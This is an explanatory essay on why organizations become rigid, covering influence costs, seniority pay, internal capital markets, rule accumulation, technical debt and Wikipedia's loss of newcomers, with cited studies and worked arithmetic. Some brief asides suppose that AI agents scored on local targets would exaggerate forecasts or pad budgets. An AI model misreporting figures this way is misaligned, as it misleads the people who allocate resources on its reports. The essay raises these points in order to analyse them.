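Members of a profession, such as engineers or lawyers, can organize across divisions because they share a training and often belong to the same outside association. Long-serving staff can organize because they know each other and may have a union. A division tends to want a larger budget, while a profession may want a veto, such as a rule that no product ships without its approval. At IBM, whole units could block each other's plans. Long-serving staff mostly want to protect their jobs and pay.

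The comparison with nations fails because a company's owners can dissolve a division, and they often do. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, a study of 165 American conglomerates that existed in 1979, found that only 53 were still independent and diversified by 1994. Another 55 had sold their unrelated divisions to concentrate on one business, and the remaining 57 had been bought or, in two cases, liquidated.

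Olson's stable countries have no equivalent of the buyers and liquidators that firms face, because nobody can sell a region that lobbies too much. Division managers can resist a sale, however, and Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) model one who entrenches herself to make it less likely.

Staff can also leave, which limits how much a coalition can take from its colleagues. This limit is weak if employees would have to start in a lower position elsewhere.

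### The cost of swaying decisions

In 1988 the economist Paul Milgrom analyzed how employees spend time influencing decisions that mainly redistribute money or jobs within a company. The lost time and any resulting bad decisions are called influence costs. They arise when a superior has discretion over something employees care about and depends on them for information.

Suppose headquarters decides which divisions to shrink by looking at their forecasts. A division can raise its forecast by *a* points if its staff spend a² hours preparing a more flattering case. If each point is worth *b* hours to the division, it gains most by maximizing

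ba − a², which gives a = b/2.

In a good year, when little depends on the forecast, *b* might be 10. The division then exaggerates by 5 points and spends 25 hours on it. If layoffs are likely and *b* rises to 40, it exaggerates by 20 points and spends 400 hours. Headquarters knows this and subtracts 20 points from every forecast, so it makes the same decision it would make with honest figures. But no division can stop exaggerating on its own, because headquarters would then judge it to be 20 points worse than it is.

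Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, conclude that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates additional influence costs in companies with several units. These costs would be smaller or absent in a single-business company, which has no sister division to take the cuts instead. This helps explain why companies sell failing units. It also means that a loss of market can cause what looks like internal decay, even in a young company.

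A company can reduce influence costs by giving superiors less discretion. If it promotes strictly by seniority, for example, nobody gains by flattering the boss. This saves the time people would otherwise spend competing for favor, though the rule sometimes promotes the wrong person and may look like a symptom of sclerosis. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, point out that a company can even choose its boundaries to reduce influence costs.

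The forecasting example doesn't depend on careers or wages. A point could be valuable because a manager fears losing her job, or equally because her division has a target to meet. An AI agent scored on its own division's budget or output would have the same reason to exaggerate, unless its training or instructions ruled that out. An agent scored on the whole company's results would gain nothing by taking money from a division that could use it better.

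### Pay that rises with service

In 1980, James Medoff and Katharine Abraham looked for seniority rents in the personnel files of two large American companies. They compared the pay of white male managers and professionals with the performance ratings their supervisors gave them. Within the same job grade, more experienced employees earned more but did not get better ratings. If the ratings measured output fairly, part of the extra pay was not for higher productivity at the time.

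Edward Lazear had proposed in 1979 that such pay could be an efficient bargain. A company pays young workers less than they produce and older workers more, so a worker caught shirking loses the high pay still to come. The bargain is fair over a career if

Σ wₜ/(1 + i)ᵗ = Σ vₜ/(1 + i)ᵗ,

where *w* is pay in year *t*, *v* is the value of the worker's output and *i* is the interest rate. Suppose a worker produces $60,000 a year for 40 years, and her pay rises steadily from $40,000 to $80,000. Ignoring interest, her total pay equals her total output. She receives $20,000 more than she produces in her last year, but she lent the company that money when she was young.

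Under this contract, she would like to keep working at $80,000 after the agreed retirement date, but the company would lose money if she did. Lazear used this to explain mandatory retirement. Medoff and Abraham's files cannot show whether the older employees' pay reflected Lazear's bargain or a rent, because pay rises faster than performance in both cases. It was his bargain only if those employees had earlier accepted less than they were worth.

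Deferred pay is useful only if staff might shirk and would mind losing future income. The same applies to the extra pay a company may offer when it cannot fully observe effort. Suppose a job costs a worker *c* in effort, and a shirker has a probability *q* of being caught and losing the wage *w*. He will work if

w − c ≥ (1 − q)w, so the wage must be at least c/q.

If *c* is $10,000 and *q* is one half, the company must pay $20,000, which leaves the worker a rent of $10,000. This rent is zero for an AI agent to which effort costs nothing.

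### When older workers stay longer

A pension reform can show what happens when senior staff stay longer than anyone planned. Italy raised its retirement requirements in December 2011, and the new rules took effect 26 days after the government presented them to parliament. Similar workers faced very different delays. Among men who had worked without a break since age 23, those born in 1951 could still retire in 2011, while those born in 1952 had to wait another four years and seven months.

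Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues (2021), in *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets*, used this to study 104,182 private firms with 10 to 200 employees. For each firm, they calculated the average retirement delay among workers who had been within three years of retiring, then compared their colleagues' careers before and after the reform. Firms with longer delays had been on a similar path to other firms before the reform.

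An additional year of delay reduced colleagues' wage growth by only 0.016 percentage points from an average of 0.64 percent, a relative drop of about 2.5 percent. The effect was larger where promotions were scarce. Wage growth fell by 8 percent in the third of firms whose employment had grown most slowly before the reform, all of which were shrinking. It hardly changed in the fastest-growing third.

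The position of the older workers also mattered. When managers retired later, fewer colleagues became managers, but delays among lower-ranking workers had no such effect. This suggests that the cause was a shortage of senior posts. In the model Bianchi and colleagues use, a capable junior employee's chance of promotion is

p = (g + d₂)/((1 − d₁)λs),

up to a maximum of 1. Here *g* is the growth rate of senior posts, *d₂* is the share of senior staff who leave, *d₁* is the share of junior staff who leave, *λ* is the share of juniors who are capable of the senior job, and *s* is the number of juniors per senior.

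Suppose a firm has 100 senior posts and 400 juniors, half of them capable. If 5 percent of the juniors leave, 190 capable ones remain. If 10 seniors retire and the firm isn't growing, a capable junior has a 5.3 percent chance of promotion. If only 5 retire, the chance falls to 2.6 percent. Since growth slows as firms age, older firms should have more trouble with blocked careers even if their senior staff are no more selfish than those at younger firms.

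In Italy, the senior staff stayed because the pension law had changed, so the study shows that senior staff can block careers without forming a coalition. An additional year of delayed retirement cost younger workers up to €718 over four years, but it cost colleagues aged 55 or over who were not yet close to retirement up to €2,951. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that these older colleagues lost the most because firms promote partly by seniority and they were next in line.

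Workers with poorer prospects did not quit more often. This fits the idea that they would have had to start lower at another firm, and it weakens the argument that the threat of leaving protects staff from their colleagues. Firms responded to each additional year of delay by increasing layoffs by 10 percent and reducing hiring by 2 percent.

A German reform produced a similar result. Women born from 1952 onward lost an early route to retirement and had to wait at least three more years. *Crowded Career Ladders?* (Badalyan, 2026) compares workplaces that employed the same number of women born between 1950 and 1953, but different numbers born after the cutoff. Each additional woman affected by the reform meant 0.163 more older women still at work, 0.075 fewer promotions of colleagues and 0.103 fewer outside hires. That is about 0.46 fewer promotions and 0.63 fewer hires for each additional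 older woman who stayed.

These results only partly support the view that seniority pay is an efficient bargain. If older workers cost more than they produce in their last years, a firm that has to keep them longer will want to cut jobs, as the Italian firms did. But a firm with few senior posts might also lay people off to make room for promotions. In Germany, the reform mainly kept workers who were costly to replace, such as managers and people in specialized occupations. Some colleagues in other occupations benefited when the older workers had skills specific to the firm. Part of the older workers' pay may therefore have been for skills that performance ratings measure poorly, rather than a rent or a deferred wage.

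AI staff would not need promotions to keep them working, so a blocked career would not discourage them. A company could still lose output if an outdated agent kept a role that a better one could fill. This could happen even if the agent had no wish to stay, but only if nobody reviewed the assignment or the agent was costly to replace.

### Insiders and outsiders

Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower developed a theory in the 1980s of how the cost of replacing employees gives them bargaining power. Insiders are employees whom the firm would have to pay to replace, through severance, recruitment and training. Outsiders are people who would do the same job for less. An insider can demand up to

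insider's wage = outsider's wage + cost of replacement.

If an outsider would take the job for $50,000, and replacing the insider would cost the equivalent of $8,000 a year, the firm will pay the insider up to $58,000. Insiders can raise that cost by refusing to train or cooperate with newcomers who accept lower pay. A group can keep its advantage this way without a formal organization, provided its members all treat these newcomers the same.

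Ordinary hiring costs seem too small to support a large rent. Badalyan cites an estimate of about two months' wages for a highly skilled worker, or 3.3 percent of pay spread over five years, though she notes that this understates the full cost of turnover. After the German reform, hiring fell most where suitable outsiders were scarce. This shows that replacement costs affect firms' decisions, but not that insiders used those costs to demand higher pay.

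An AI agent with no need for a wage would not use the cost of replacing it to get higher pay, but the supplier that rents it out could use that cost to charge the company more.

### Why weak divisions might get more money

Headquarters can add value by moving money from divisions with poor prospects to those with good ones. Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), explain why it might do the opposite. In their model, a division manager can spend time running his division or improving his chances of getting another job, perhaps by giving speeches at industry conferences. Let *h* be his total time and *r* the time he spends on outside contacts. He stops adding to *r* when

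G′(r) = γθF′(h − r).

The left side is how much another hour improves his outside offer. The right side is what he loses by taking the hour from his division, where *F* describes how output rises with his effort, *θ* is the division's productivity, and *γ* is the small fraction of its output that he enjoys as perks and prestige. In a weak division *θ* is low, so he loses less by looking elsewhere and spends more time doing it.

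The chief executive must then offer him something to stay. Suppose he wants another $100,000. She could pay him in cash, but the money would come out of an operating budget she could otherwise spend on things she likes. She could instead move investment into his division, raising its output by $2 million. If he enjoys 5 percent of output, this is also worth $100,000 to him.

Suppose that the strong division loses $3 million of output as a result. The company loses $1 million overall, but if the chief executive also enjoys only 5 percent of output, she loses just $50,000. She therefore prefers to pay the weak division's manager with other people's investment money rather than cash. The strong division's manager loses too, but he stays because his job is still better than any other he could get. If both managers were about to leave, taking money from one to satisfy the other would not help,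 and she would pay them both in cash.

This explanation requires both the manager and the chief executive to be self-interested. A manager who could not leave for a better job, or did not want one, could not use his outside contacts as a threat. A chief executive who acted only for the owners would pay the manager in cash. In this model, replacing either of them with an AI agent that wanted nothing for itself would remove the distortion.

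In *The Cost of Diversity* (2000), Rajan, Servaes and Zingales give an explanation that does not require wages or careers. NBER's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a summary of their working paper, illustrates it with Gucci handbags and perfume. Both lines benefit from the brand's reputation, but either could raise its own profit by lowering quality.

Suppose a firm's perfume division would earn $6 million by cutting quality and $5 million by maintaining it, but poor perfume would cost the handbag division $10 million. Headquarters might finance a new perfume counter that raises the profit from good perfume to $7 million, even though the same money would earn more in handbags. This favors the weaker division, but it protects the brand by making good perfume more profitable than poor perfume. It may be the best headquarters can do if it cannot order the perfume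 division to maintain quality.

The perfume manager might cut quality to impress other employers, but a target based on perfume's profit would be enough to cause the cut. An AI manager with that target would make the same choice. In this second case the cause is a local objective, because the problem would disappear if the target included the damage to the handbag business.

### What the investment records show

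Rajan and colleagues predicted that a company would move money to its better divisions when its divisions were similar, but could move it to the worst when they were very different. They tested this with American companies' reports on their lines of business from 1979 to 1993. The more the divisions' prospects differed, the less the company was worth, and money moved between divisions in the direction they had predicted. On average, diversified companies were worth 9.6 percent less than comparable single-business firms, although some were worth more.

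Klein (2001) followed 36 large conglomerates from 1966 to 1974 and found no conglomerate discount in the 1960s, but by the early 1970s the conglomerates were less valuable and less profitable than stand-alone firms. The decline could mean that internal conflicts take time to develop. It could also reflect changes in the companies' markets or poor acquisitions, since the conglomerates were still buying businesses.

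The evidence on transfers depends heavily on Tobin's q. A division has no share price of its own, so researchers usually estimate its prospects from the q of independent firms in its industry. This is a noisy measure, and noise makes investment seem less responsive to prospects than it is. In a simple regression,

estimated response = true response × V/(V + N),

where *V* is the variance of true prospects and *N* is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, the estimate is half the true response. A company that allocates its money well can then appear to neglect its best divisions. Whited (2001), in *Is It Inefficient Investment that Causes the Diversification Discount?*, corrected for this error and found no evidence of inefficient allocation.

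Investment after a breakup is also hard to interpret. The 1979 conglomerates that refocused went on to invest more like independent firms, which suggests that selling divisions improved their investment. But *Spin-offs, Divestitures, and Conglomerate Investment*, by Colak and Whited, found that companies that sell or spin off divisions differ in important ways from those that don't. Whatever led a company to sell might also have improved its investment.

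Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner (2010), in *Opening the Black Box*, avoided some of these problems by using the internal accounts of one conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees and 20 business units. The accounts covered each unit's planned and actual investment over five years. Units spent less than their approved budgets nearly 85 percent of the time, which suggests that their managers had asked for more than they expected to need.

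Headquarters sold stakes in unrelated companies eight times during the period, bringing in large sums that the units had not planned for. Investment rose by about 40 percent on average in those quarters, and by about 40 percent more for powerful and well-connected managers than for their peers. Glaser and colleagues measured power and connections using factors including the managers' careers, their networks at work and their similarity to the chief executive. Differences in managers' ability did not seem to explain the gap.

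The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), reports that the powerful managers invested too much and that their units later performed worse. This is better evidence of misallocation than a comparison based on q, though it covers only one company. Any unit that gains from having money in reserve has a reason to pad its budget, so AI managers might do it too. Favors based on shared careers and friendships would be harder to reproduce among agents that have neither.

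Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024) surveyed chief financial officers for *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* and found that top managers use layers of approval, divisional budgets, reporting requirements and pay schemes to counter opportunism in the divisions. An honest manager with a good project has to go through the same approvals, so these controls can slow a company down even where nobody is seeking rents.

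## Counts of rules in organizations and of debt in software

Top managers add approvals and reports to keep their divisions honest, but organizations also write rules after accidents, lawsuits and ordinary mistakes. Rules accumulate when people add more than they repeal. Researchers have tracked this accumulation through the archives of a university, a bank and a UNESCO program, and psychologists have tested whether people overlook that they could remove something. Programmers call a similar problem technical debt. Both rules and technical debt can build up even when nobody gains from them, although the archives don't support the common belief that rules multiply without limit.

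### Why a rule outlives its reason

A rule often starts with a failure. For example, a company pays a forged invoice and then requires a second signature on every payment. If the rule works, forged invoices stop getting through, and employees who join later see only the extra signature.

A quiet period is weak evidence that the rule is useful. Suppose that without the rule, a forgery would get through in 5 percent of years. The chance of ten years without a forgery would then be 60 percent (0.95¹⁰) with a useless rule and 100 percent with a perfect one, so ten quiet years do little to show which kind of rule it is. The tea examiners' low rejection rate was ambiguous for a similar reason.

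Keeping the rule and removing it also affect different people. If the second signature takes ten minutes a year from each of 1,000 employees, the company loses 167 hours, about a month of one person's work, but no employee loses enough to campaign against it. A treasurer who abolishes the rule will have to answer for the next forgery. She may keep it to protect herself from blame or to protect the company from a risk she can't estimate. If her department's target counts only losses from fraud, the 167 hours don't enter her decision.

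### The arithmetic of a growing rulebook

Take a company that starts with no rules, adds *b* rules a year and repeals a fraction *d* of the existing ones. After *t* years it has

R = (b/d)(1 − (1 − d)ᵗ).

If the company starts with no rules, adds 10 a year and repeals 2 percent of the total each year, it has about 166 after 20 years. The number eventually levels off near 500, because repealing 2 percent of 500 removes 10 rules a year, as many as the company adds. Reaching half that level takes about 34 years, so rules can accumulate for most of a career even if their number has a limit.

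Rules can also conflict or depend on each other. The number of possible pairs among *n* rules is n(n − 1)/2, so roughly tripling the number of rules from 166 to 500 increases the number of pairs about ninefold, from about 13,700 to 124,750. Most pairs consist of unrelated rules, such as one on travel expenses and one on laboratory fires, but anyone who wants to change a rule has to find out which others are related to it. *The Dynamics of Embedded Rules* points out that rules in healthcare often become connected to one another.

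Doubling the repeal rate to 4 percent halves the long-run number of rules to 250 and cuts the number of pairs of rules to about a quarter. The benefit comes slowly. After 20 years the company would still have 140 rules, only 26 fewer than at the 2 percent rate.

The stock levels off in this example because repeals increase with the number of rules. If a committee had time to repeal only two rules a year, however many there were, the stock would grow by eight a year. This cause would be structural, since even a selfless committee can run out of time. Growth would be faster still if existing rules led to new ones. If each rule led to 0.05 new ones a year and the company repealed 2 percent of its rules annually, the stock would grow by 3 percent a year and double about every 23 years.

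### What the rule archives show

The German sociologist Max Weber expected something like this endless growth. He feared that rules would form an "iron cage" around the people who lived under them, as Larsen recounts in *The Second Law of Bureaucracy*, a summary of rule research for managers.

In *Limits to bureaucratic growth*, Schulz (1998) used the records of a large American research university to test whether an organization writes new rules faster when it already has many. Schulz found that the university wrote them more slowly. Larsen reports that the total number of rules still rose, but by shrinking amounts.

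Schulz explains this as learning. The first time a problem comes up, people work out a solution and write it down as a rule. When it comes up again, they apply the rule, so they meet fewer new problems and have less reason to write new rules. In the example above, if each existing rule reduced the number of new rules written each year by 0.02, the stock would settle at 250, the same as if the company had doubled its repeal rate.

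Repeal is better for the company than this kind of learning, which extends old rules to new problems. According to Larsen, Schulz found that such stretching was very common and doubted that a rule written for one problem would be the best response to another. Organizations also tend to deal with their most serious problems first, so their most important rules may contain their oldest knowledge. Schulz's result is good evidence against runaway growth in the number of rules, but an organization could stop writing rules and still be rigid.

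In *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou tracked Stanford University's rules from 1891 to 1987. Vakkuri's Finnish review of the book, *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (2002), reports that Stanford created more rules than it dropped, but that growth was not exponential. New administrative rules tended to follow problems such as falling public funding, rising enrollment and more outside regulation. Academic rules, which cover matters like degrees and appointments, depended less on such events, although new legislation also led to more academic rules. *Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2016) examines the same link between outside and internal rules at the gas company Gasunie.

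Stanford grew from 500 students to more than 12,500, so its archive helps to separate the effects of age and size. March and his co-authors found no direct connection between the university's growth and the number of its rules. They suggest that earlier researchers may have mistaken an effect of age for an effect of size.

History did matter, but through changes of regime rather than a steady build-up. March and his co-authors divided Stanford's history into regimes, periods with their own approach to rule-making. One began when the university created an administrative guide in 1961. Rule-makers tend to find their own regime's rules sensible, so they added and revised fewer until the regime changed. Removing old rules also made room for new ones, which suggests that the effect of a single purge would fade. In the example with learning, cutting the stock of rules from 250 to 100 would raise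 the number of new rules from 5 to 8 a year.

Larsen reports that Schulz nonetheless recommended abandoning rules wholesale, because the rules that replaced them would deal with current problems. Schulz also proposed automatic expiry dates, so that a rule would end unless somebody acted to keep it.

Stanford is only one university, and Vakkuri notes that unwritten rules, which the archive leaves out, can matter more than written ones. Counting rules also doesn't measure how often they change. Osadchiy (2011), in *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*, cites a study by Beck and Kieser, who found 246 personnel rules at a German bank and about 655 changes to them over 18 years, an average of roughly one change per rule every seven years. The bank could clearly revise its rules, though a revision can also add exceptions and make a rule longer.

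Rules are harder to revise when more people have to agree. Osadchiy studied the rules of UNESCO's World Heritage program from 1977 to 2004 and found that changes tended to take longer when the rule makers were more culturally diverse. Olson expected coalitions to decide slowly for much the same reason.

The number of rules can also fall. *Weber and legal rule evolution*, a study of a regional water law over 90 years, found that periods of gradual expansion ended in sudden collapses. The law expanded mostly through revisions of existing sections, for reasons that included court interpretations, changes in political parties and wars, but it ended up smaller and tighter.

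### Do people overlook removal?

Repeal rates might be low partly because people don't think of removing rules. Adams, Converse, Hales and Klotz tested this kind of oversight in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Nature, 2021), using eight tasks and 1,585 participants. In one task, 94 people had to make a pattern of colored squares symmetrical by adding or removing squares. According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, 73 added squares, 18 removed squares and 3 kept the same number.

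In another experiment, Adams and her colleagues offered 197 people on a university campus a dollar to stabilize the roof of a Lego structure. The roof rested on a single block at the corner of a wide pillar. Participants could add blocks for 10 cents each, or remove the single block so that the roof lay flat on the pillar. Forty of the 98 people who were told only the price of adding blocks removed the single block, compared with 60 of the 99 who were also told that removing pieces was free.

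This cue raised the share who removed the block from 41 to 61 percent. Meyvis and Yoon, in *Adding is Favoured over Subtracting in Problem Solving*, conclude that people fail to consider solutions that remove something, rather than considering and rejecting them. In the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, Converse compares the habit to the mental shortcut that makes diners in a seafood restaurant think of fish without first ruling out lasagna. Participants were more likely to remove things after practice. They were less likely to do so when they also had to keep track of numbers on a screen, as Scientific American reports in *Our Brain Typically Overlooks This Brilliant Problem-Solving Strategy*. If the same is true at work, busy managers will overlook removal most often.

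The evidence closest to real rule-making comes from 651 suggestions for improvement that people sent to an incoming university president. Only 11 percent involved removing a regulation, practice or program. This doesn't prove that people overlooked removals, because nobody knows how many would have been best, and the university may have needed more additions than removals.

The size of the effect is also in dispute. Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, object that the experiments encouraged adding. The instructions mentioned adding before subtracting, about 63 percent of the grid squares started empty, and a figure in front of the Lego tower drew attention away from the block at the back.

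Later studies partly answer these objections. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström tested 58 adults and 58 children in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (2024). Changing the order of "add" and "take away" in the Lego instructions made no difference. But adults showed no preference for adding on the neutral grids, and Swedish adults removed things more often than Americans did. A larger replication in 2022 found a preference for adding, with 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones, according to FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*.

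People are also less likely to add when removal is clearly less work. In *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make a small grid symmetrical by adding or removing. In their second study, 69 percent added when both methods took the same number of steps, but only 40 percent did when removal took fewer. The GPT models they tested were more inclined to add than people were. Employees seldom have such a clear comparison for a rule, because they can't count the failures it prevents.

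The experiments suggest a simple remedy: asking explicitly what could be removed. The Lego cue made removal about one and a half times as common. If a similar question raised a company's repeal rate from 2 to 3 percent, the long-run stock would fall from 500 rules to 333. It is uncertain whether a reminder would work as well on rules, which, unlike Lego blocks, have supporters. Hal Arkes, a decision researcher interviewed by Science News, thinks leaders avoid cuts because adding people and money makes friends. If he is right, a reminder won't remove the part of their reluctance that comes from personal interest.

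### Technical debt

Technical debt is the extra future work created by software choices that were quick or convenient at the time. The programmer Ward Cunningham proposed the comparison with borrowing in 1992, after working on WyCash, a system for managing investments. The system contained almost one thousand classes, or program components, according to his paper *The WyCash Report Writer* (1991). Programs like this had to keep changing because the financial markets frequently introduced new kinds of securities.

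Cunningham thought a little debt was useful if programmers soon repaid it by rewriting the code. The interest is the extra time they spend working with code that isn't quite right. Cutter Consortium's *Ward Cunningham* quotes his warning that the debt could bring an entire engineering organization to a standstill.

A simple example shows how. Suppose a team has 240 working days a year, and a quick change to its program takes two days. Each quick change leaves behind a shortcut that adds a twentieth of a day, or 24 minutes, to every later change. The nth change then takes

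2 + 0.05(n − 1) days.

With the quick method, the team finishes 66 changes in the first year, 38 in the second and 30 in the third. If it spent three days on each change and took no shortcuts, it would finish 80 every year. The quick method stays ahead for the first 41 changes, which take about six months. A team that has to show results in its first three months would therefore choose the quick method even if its programmers were neither lazy nor selfish, because it would finish 23 changes instead of 20.

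Communications of the ACM's *Managing Technical Debt* points out that teams take on technical debt for many reasons, not all of them bad. Fowler's *Technical Debt* classifies debt by whether programmers took it on deliberately and whether they were prudent or reckless. For instance, a team might prudently use shortcuts in a trial version it expects to throw away.

Debt can also accumulate without any particular bad decision. In his 1980 law of increasing complexity, one of several laws of software evolution, the computer scientist Meir Lehman stated that a program becomes more complex as people keep changing it, unless they work to maintain or reduce that complexity. Decay therefore depends on upkeep as well as age, and upkeep offsets growing complexity in the same way that repeal offsets the addition of new rules.

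Debt is harder to count than rules. A thousand lines of code may be clear or tangled, so the length of a program is a poor guide to how much work it will take to change. A more direct measure is the time programmers need for similar changes in different parts of the program, but this requires a clean part to compare against.

### How far the comparison goes

Old code and old rules are hard to remove for some of the same reasons. Other parts of the program may use the code, just as other rules may refer to the rule. Its purpose may also be unclear. A check that looks redundant might have been added for a customer who left years ago, or it might still prevent an error. Removal can also do immediate harm. The article *Technical debt* warns that changing software already in use risks outages, financial losses and legal claims, and compares this to a rise in the interest rate.

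Programmers have an advantage, however, because they can delete the code in a copy of the program, run tests and restore it if something breaks. An organization can suspend a rule in one department, but it may learn little from the trial. If an essential rule prevents a failure that would otherwise occur in only 5 percent of years, a one-year trial without the rule has a 95 percent chance of going well. Software tests can also miss rare failures, since they only cover cases that somebody thought to include.

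Rules are also more likely to have defenders. Requiring a second signature gives somebody authority, and perhaps a job, while few people would fight to keep a duplicated piece of code. But employees can quietly ignore a rule that no longer makes sense, whereas a computer will carry out an obsolete instruction every time.

AI staff with no jobs to protect would have less reason to defend rules out of self-interest, and they could review rules faster. Checking all 124,750 pairs among 500 rules at one minute each would take a person about a year of full-time work, while a hundred copies of an agent working at the same speed could finish in 21 hours. They might find contradictions this way, but they would not learn why a rule was written unless someone had recorded the reason. They might also follow obsolete rules more literally than employees do. People can keep adding to the instructions they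 write for AI agents, just as unpaid editors have added to Wikipedia's rules, so an AI organization would still need someone to record the reasons for rules and decide which to repeal.

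## Rules and ruling groups in organizations of unpaid volunteers

Volunteers have no wages, departmental budgets or pensions to protect, so those interests can't be the reason if their organization becomes rigid or a few early members end up running it. The best-documented cases are wikis, websites that readers can edit, because the software records the author and time of every change. On Wikipedia, the largest wiki, volunteers write the articles and the rules, and serve as administrators, who can delete pages and block users. Studies of Wikipedia and hundreds of smaller wikis found that they became harder for newcomers to join as they aged. The reason is less certain, partly because unpaid people may still want status or control.

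### Early rules that stayed on top

Butler, Joyce and Pike (2008), in *Don't look now, but we've created a bureaucracy*, found that Wikipedia had developed many kinds of policies and procedures despite the flexibility of wiki software. They measured complexity partly by how much each policy's word count had changed since its first version. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Wikipedia and Rules Proliferation* (2009), called their findings a dramatic example of how sets of rules expand, and compared that expansion to the growth of American copyright law.

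By August 2015 the English Wikipedia had 1,976 pages about how editors should behave. Of these, 56 were policies, 113 were guidelines, and 1,255 were essays, which have no official force. Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016), in *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, ranked the pages by how likely a reader following links at random was to land on them. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.87 between pages' scores in 2001 and in 2015. Eleven of the top twenty pages dated from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3 percent of its peak number of active editors.

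Links help explain this stability. Among pages with fewer than 100 incoming links, the number of links grew by about 13 percent a year on average, and slightly more slowly for pages with fewer than ten. At those rates, a page with 50 links gains six or seven a year, while a page with five gains one about every two years. An older page with more links can stay ahead even if nobody defends it, as long as people writing new pages cite the rules they already know.

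But many early pages never became important, and age did not predict a page's rank once Heaberlin and DeDeo accounted for other features, such as how many people had edited it. The first editors may simply have chosen some good rules, or later editors may have joined because they liked those rules. A rule requiring neutral articles, which tops the ranking, is useful to an encyclopedia of any size. Other rules could favor the first editors without anyone intending it. For example, if they were students with free time during the day, they might write rules that assume quick replies to criticism. People with less flexible jobs would then be at a disadvantage in disputes.

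New policies also became rare. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that Wikipedia introduced a formal process for proposing policies in 2005, and that editors accepted 27 of 217 proposals that year and 24 of 348 in 2006. By 2011 the yearly number of proposals had fallen to 16. The acceptance rate stayed at about 7.5 percent after 2006, so there were fewer new policies because people proposed fewer. People may have given up, or the existing rules may have covered most problems, as Schulz found at an American university.

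Changes to existing rules are better evidence of entrenchment. Over time, Wikipedia editors became more likely to undo each other's changes to policies and guidelines, and they undid newer editors' changes most often. The trend was much weaker for essays. People wrote 69 essays in 2005 and at least 185 a year from 2007, so plenty of people still had ideas about how to run Wikipedia. In 2006, 22 percent of new essays started as failed policy proposals.

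### Why newcomers stopped staying

The English Wikipedia had 56,400 active editors in March 2007, counting everyone who made at least five edits a month. The number then declined through about 2011, when Halfaker and colleagues' data end. Five raters judged the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year, without seeing the dates, to check whether newcomers had become worse. The share who seemed to be acting in good faith fell from 92 percent in early 2005 to 80 percent in early 2006, then stayed about the same.

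Other editors then became more likely to undo these good-faith newcomers' edits. The share of newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1 percent in early 2006 to 18.2 percent a year later. Over the same year, the share who were still editing at least two months after their first session fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent, and it did not recover.

A drop like this can shrink a community even if its established members leave no faster than before. If *N* good-faith newcomers arrive each month, a share *s* of them stay, and a share *d* of established editors leave each month, the number of editors settles at

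E = Ns/d.

If 4,000 newcomers arrive and 5 percent of established editors leave each month, the long-run number of established editors falls from about 20,500 to 9,400 when *s*, the share of newcomers who stay, falls from 25.6 to 11.7 percent.

The increase in undone edits can explain only part of the fall in *s*. Even if nobody whose edit was undone had ever come back, and everyone else had been as likely to stay as before, the share of newcomers who stayed would have fallen only from 25.6 to 22.3 percent. These figures leave out newcomers whose new articles were deleted, so rejection may have mattered more. But Halfaker and colleagues found that even after accounting for both kinds of rejection, newcomers became less likely to stay over the years. Something else was discouraging them, perhaps the number of rules or the impersonal way in which editors enforced them.

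Part of that enforcement was automatic. Volunteers had built software to deal with vandalism. One program, ClueBot NG, removed more than 40,000 damaging edits a month, half of them within five seconds. Another, Huggle, gives its user a queue of suspicious edits to accept or reject with a click. By mid-2008, three-quarters of new users received their first message through such tools.

By custom, a Wikipedia editor whose edit is undone can raise the matter on the article's discussion page and get a reply. Editors who undid a newcomer's work by hand replied 56 percent of the time in 2010, but users of Huggle, a semi-automated tool for reviewing and undoing edits, replied 7 percent of the time on average. Another 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after a bot had undone their edits, and none of the major bots could answer. Good-faith newcomers were less likely to stay if their edits were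 rejected using a tool, although the estimate is very imprecise.

Volunteers could cause this without being selfish, by pursuing a narrow goal. A Huggle user succeeds by clearing a queue of edits, and can't tell from the queue whether a clumsy first edit came from someone who might have contributed for years. The tools improved quality control, and without them, Halfaker and colleagues expected, Wikipedia would need far more volunteer effort. A bot can also turn people away, even though it has no status to defend, if its designers measure only the damage it removes.

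### Whether a mature encyclopedia needs fewer editors

The decline in editors might be healthy. Once volunteers have written most of an encyclopedia, they may need fewer people to maintain it, and rejecting more edits may protect work that is already good. The community had also deliberately raised its standards. In 2006, Wikipedia's founder Jimmy Wales urged editors to put quality ahead of quantity, and a libel case led the community to tighten the rules for biographies of living people.

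Halfaker and colleagues doubted that Wikipedia was finished, because only 0.36 percent of articles had a "good" rating and most of the 1,000 most important articles were still poor. Women also made only 9 percent of edits in one study, and articles of particular interest to women were shorter. Wikipedia therefore needed more work, but newcomers might still have struggled to do it. Newcomers in 2009 typically edited articles four times as long as those edited by newcomers in 2004, and their edits were more likely to be rejected on longer articles. A beginner can write the first paragraph about a river more easily than improve a long article that already has sources. Rejections could therefore rise as articles improve, even if established editors are no less welcoming.

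More recent research is evidence against the explanation that too few people wanted to contribute. *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites*, a University of Washington article from May 2025, describes Benjamin Mako Hill's research on volunteer-written sites in many fields. The amount of new content typically grew quickly for five to seven years, then gradually declined while readership kept rising. Hill rejects the idea that contributors had run out of easy tasks, because attempts to add or edit content kept increasing while contributing became harder. However, popular sites also attract more people who want to damage them, so the number of attempts doesn't show how many good contributions the sites turned away.

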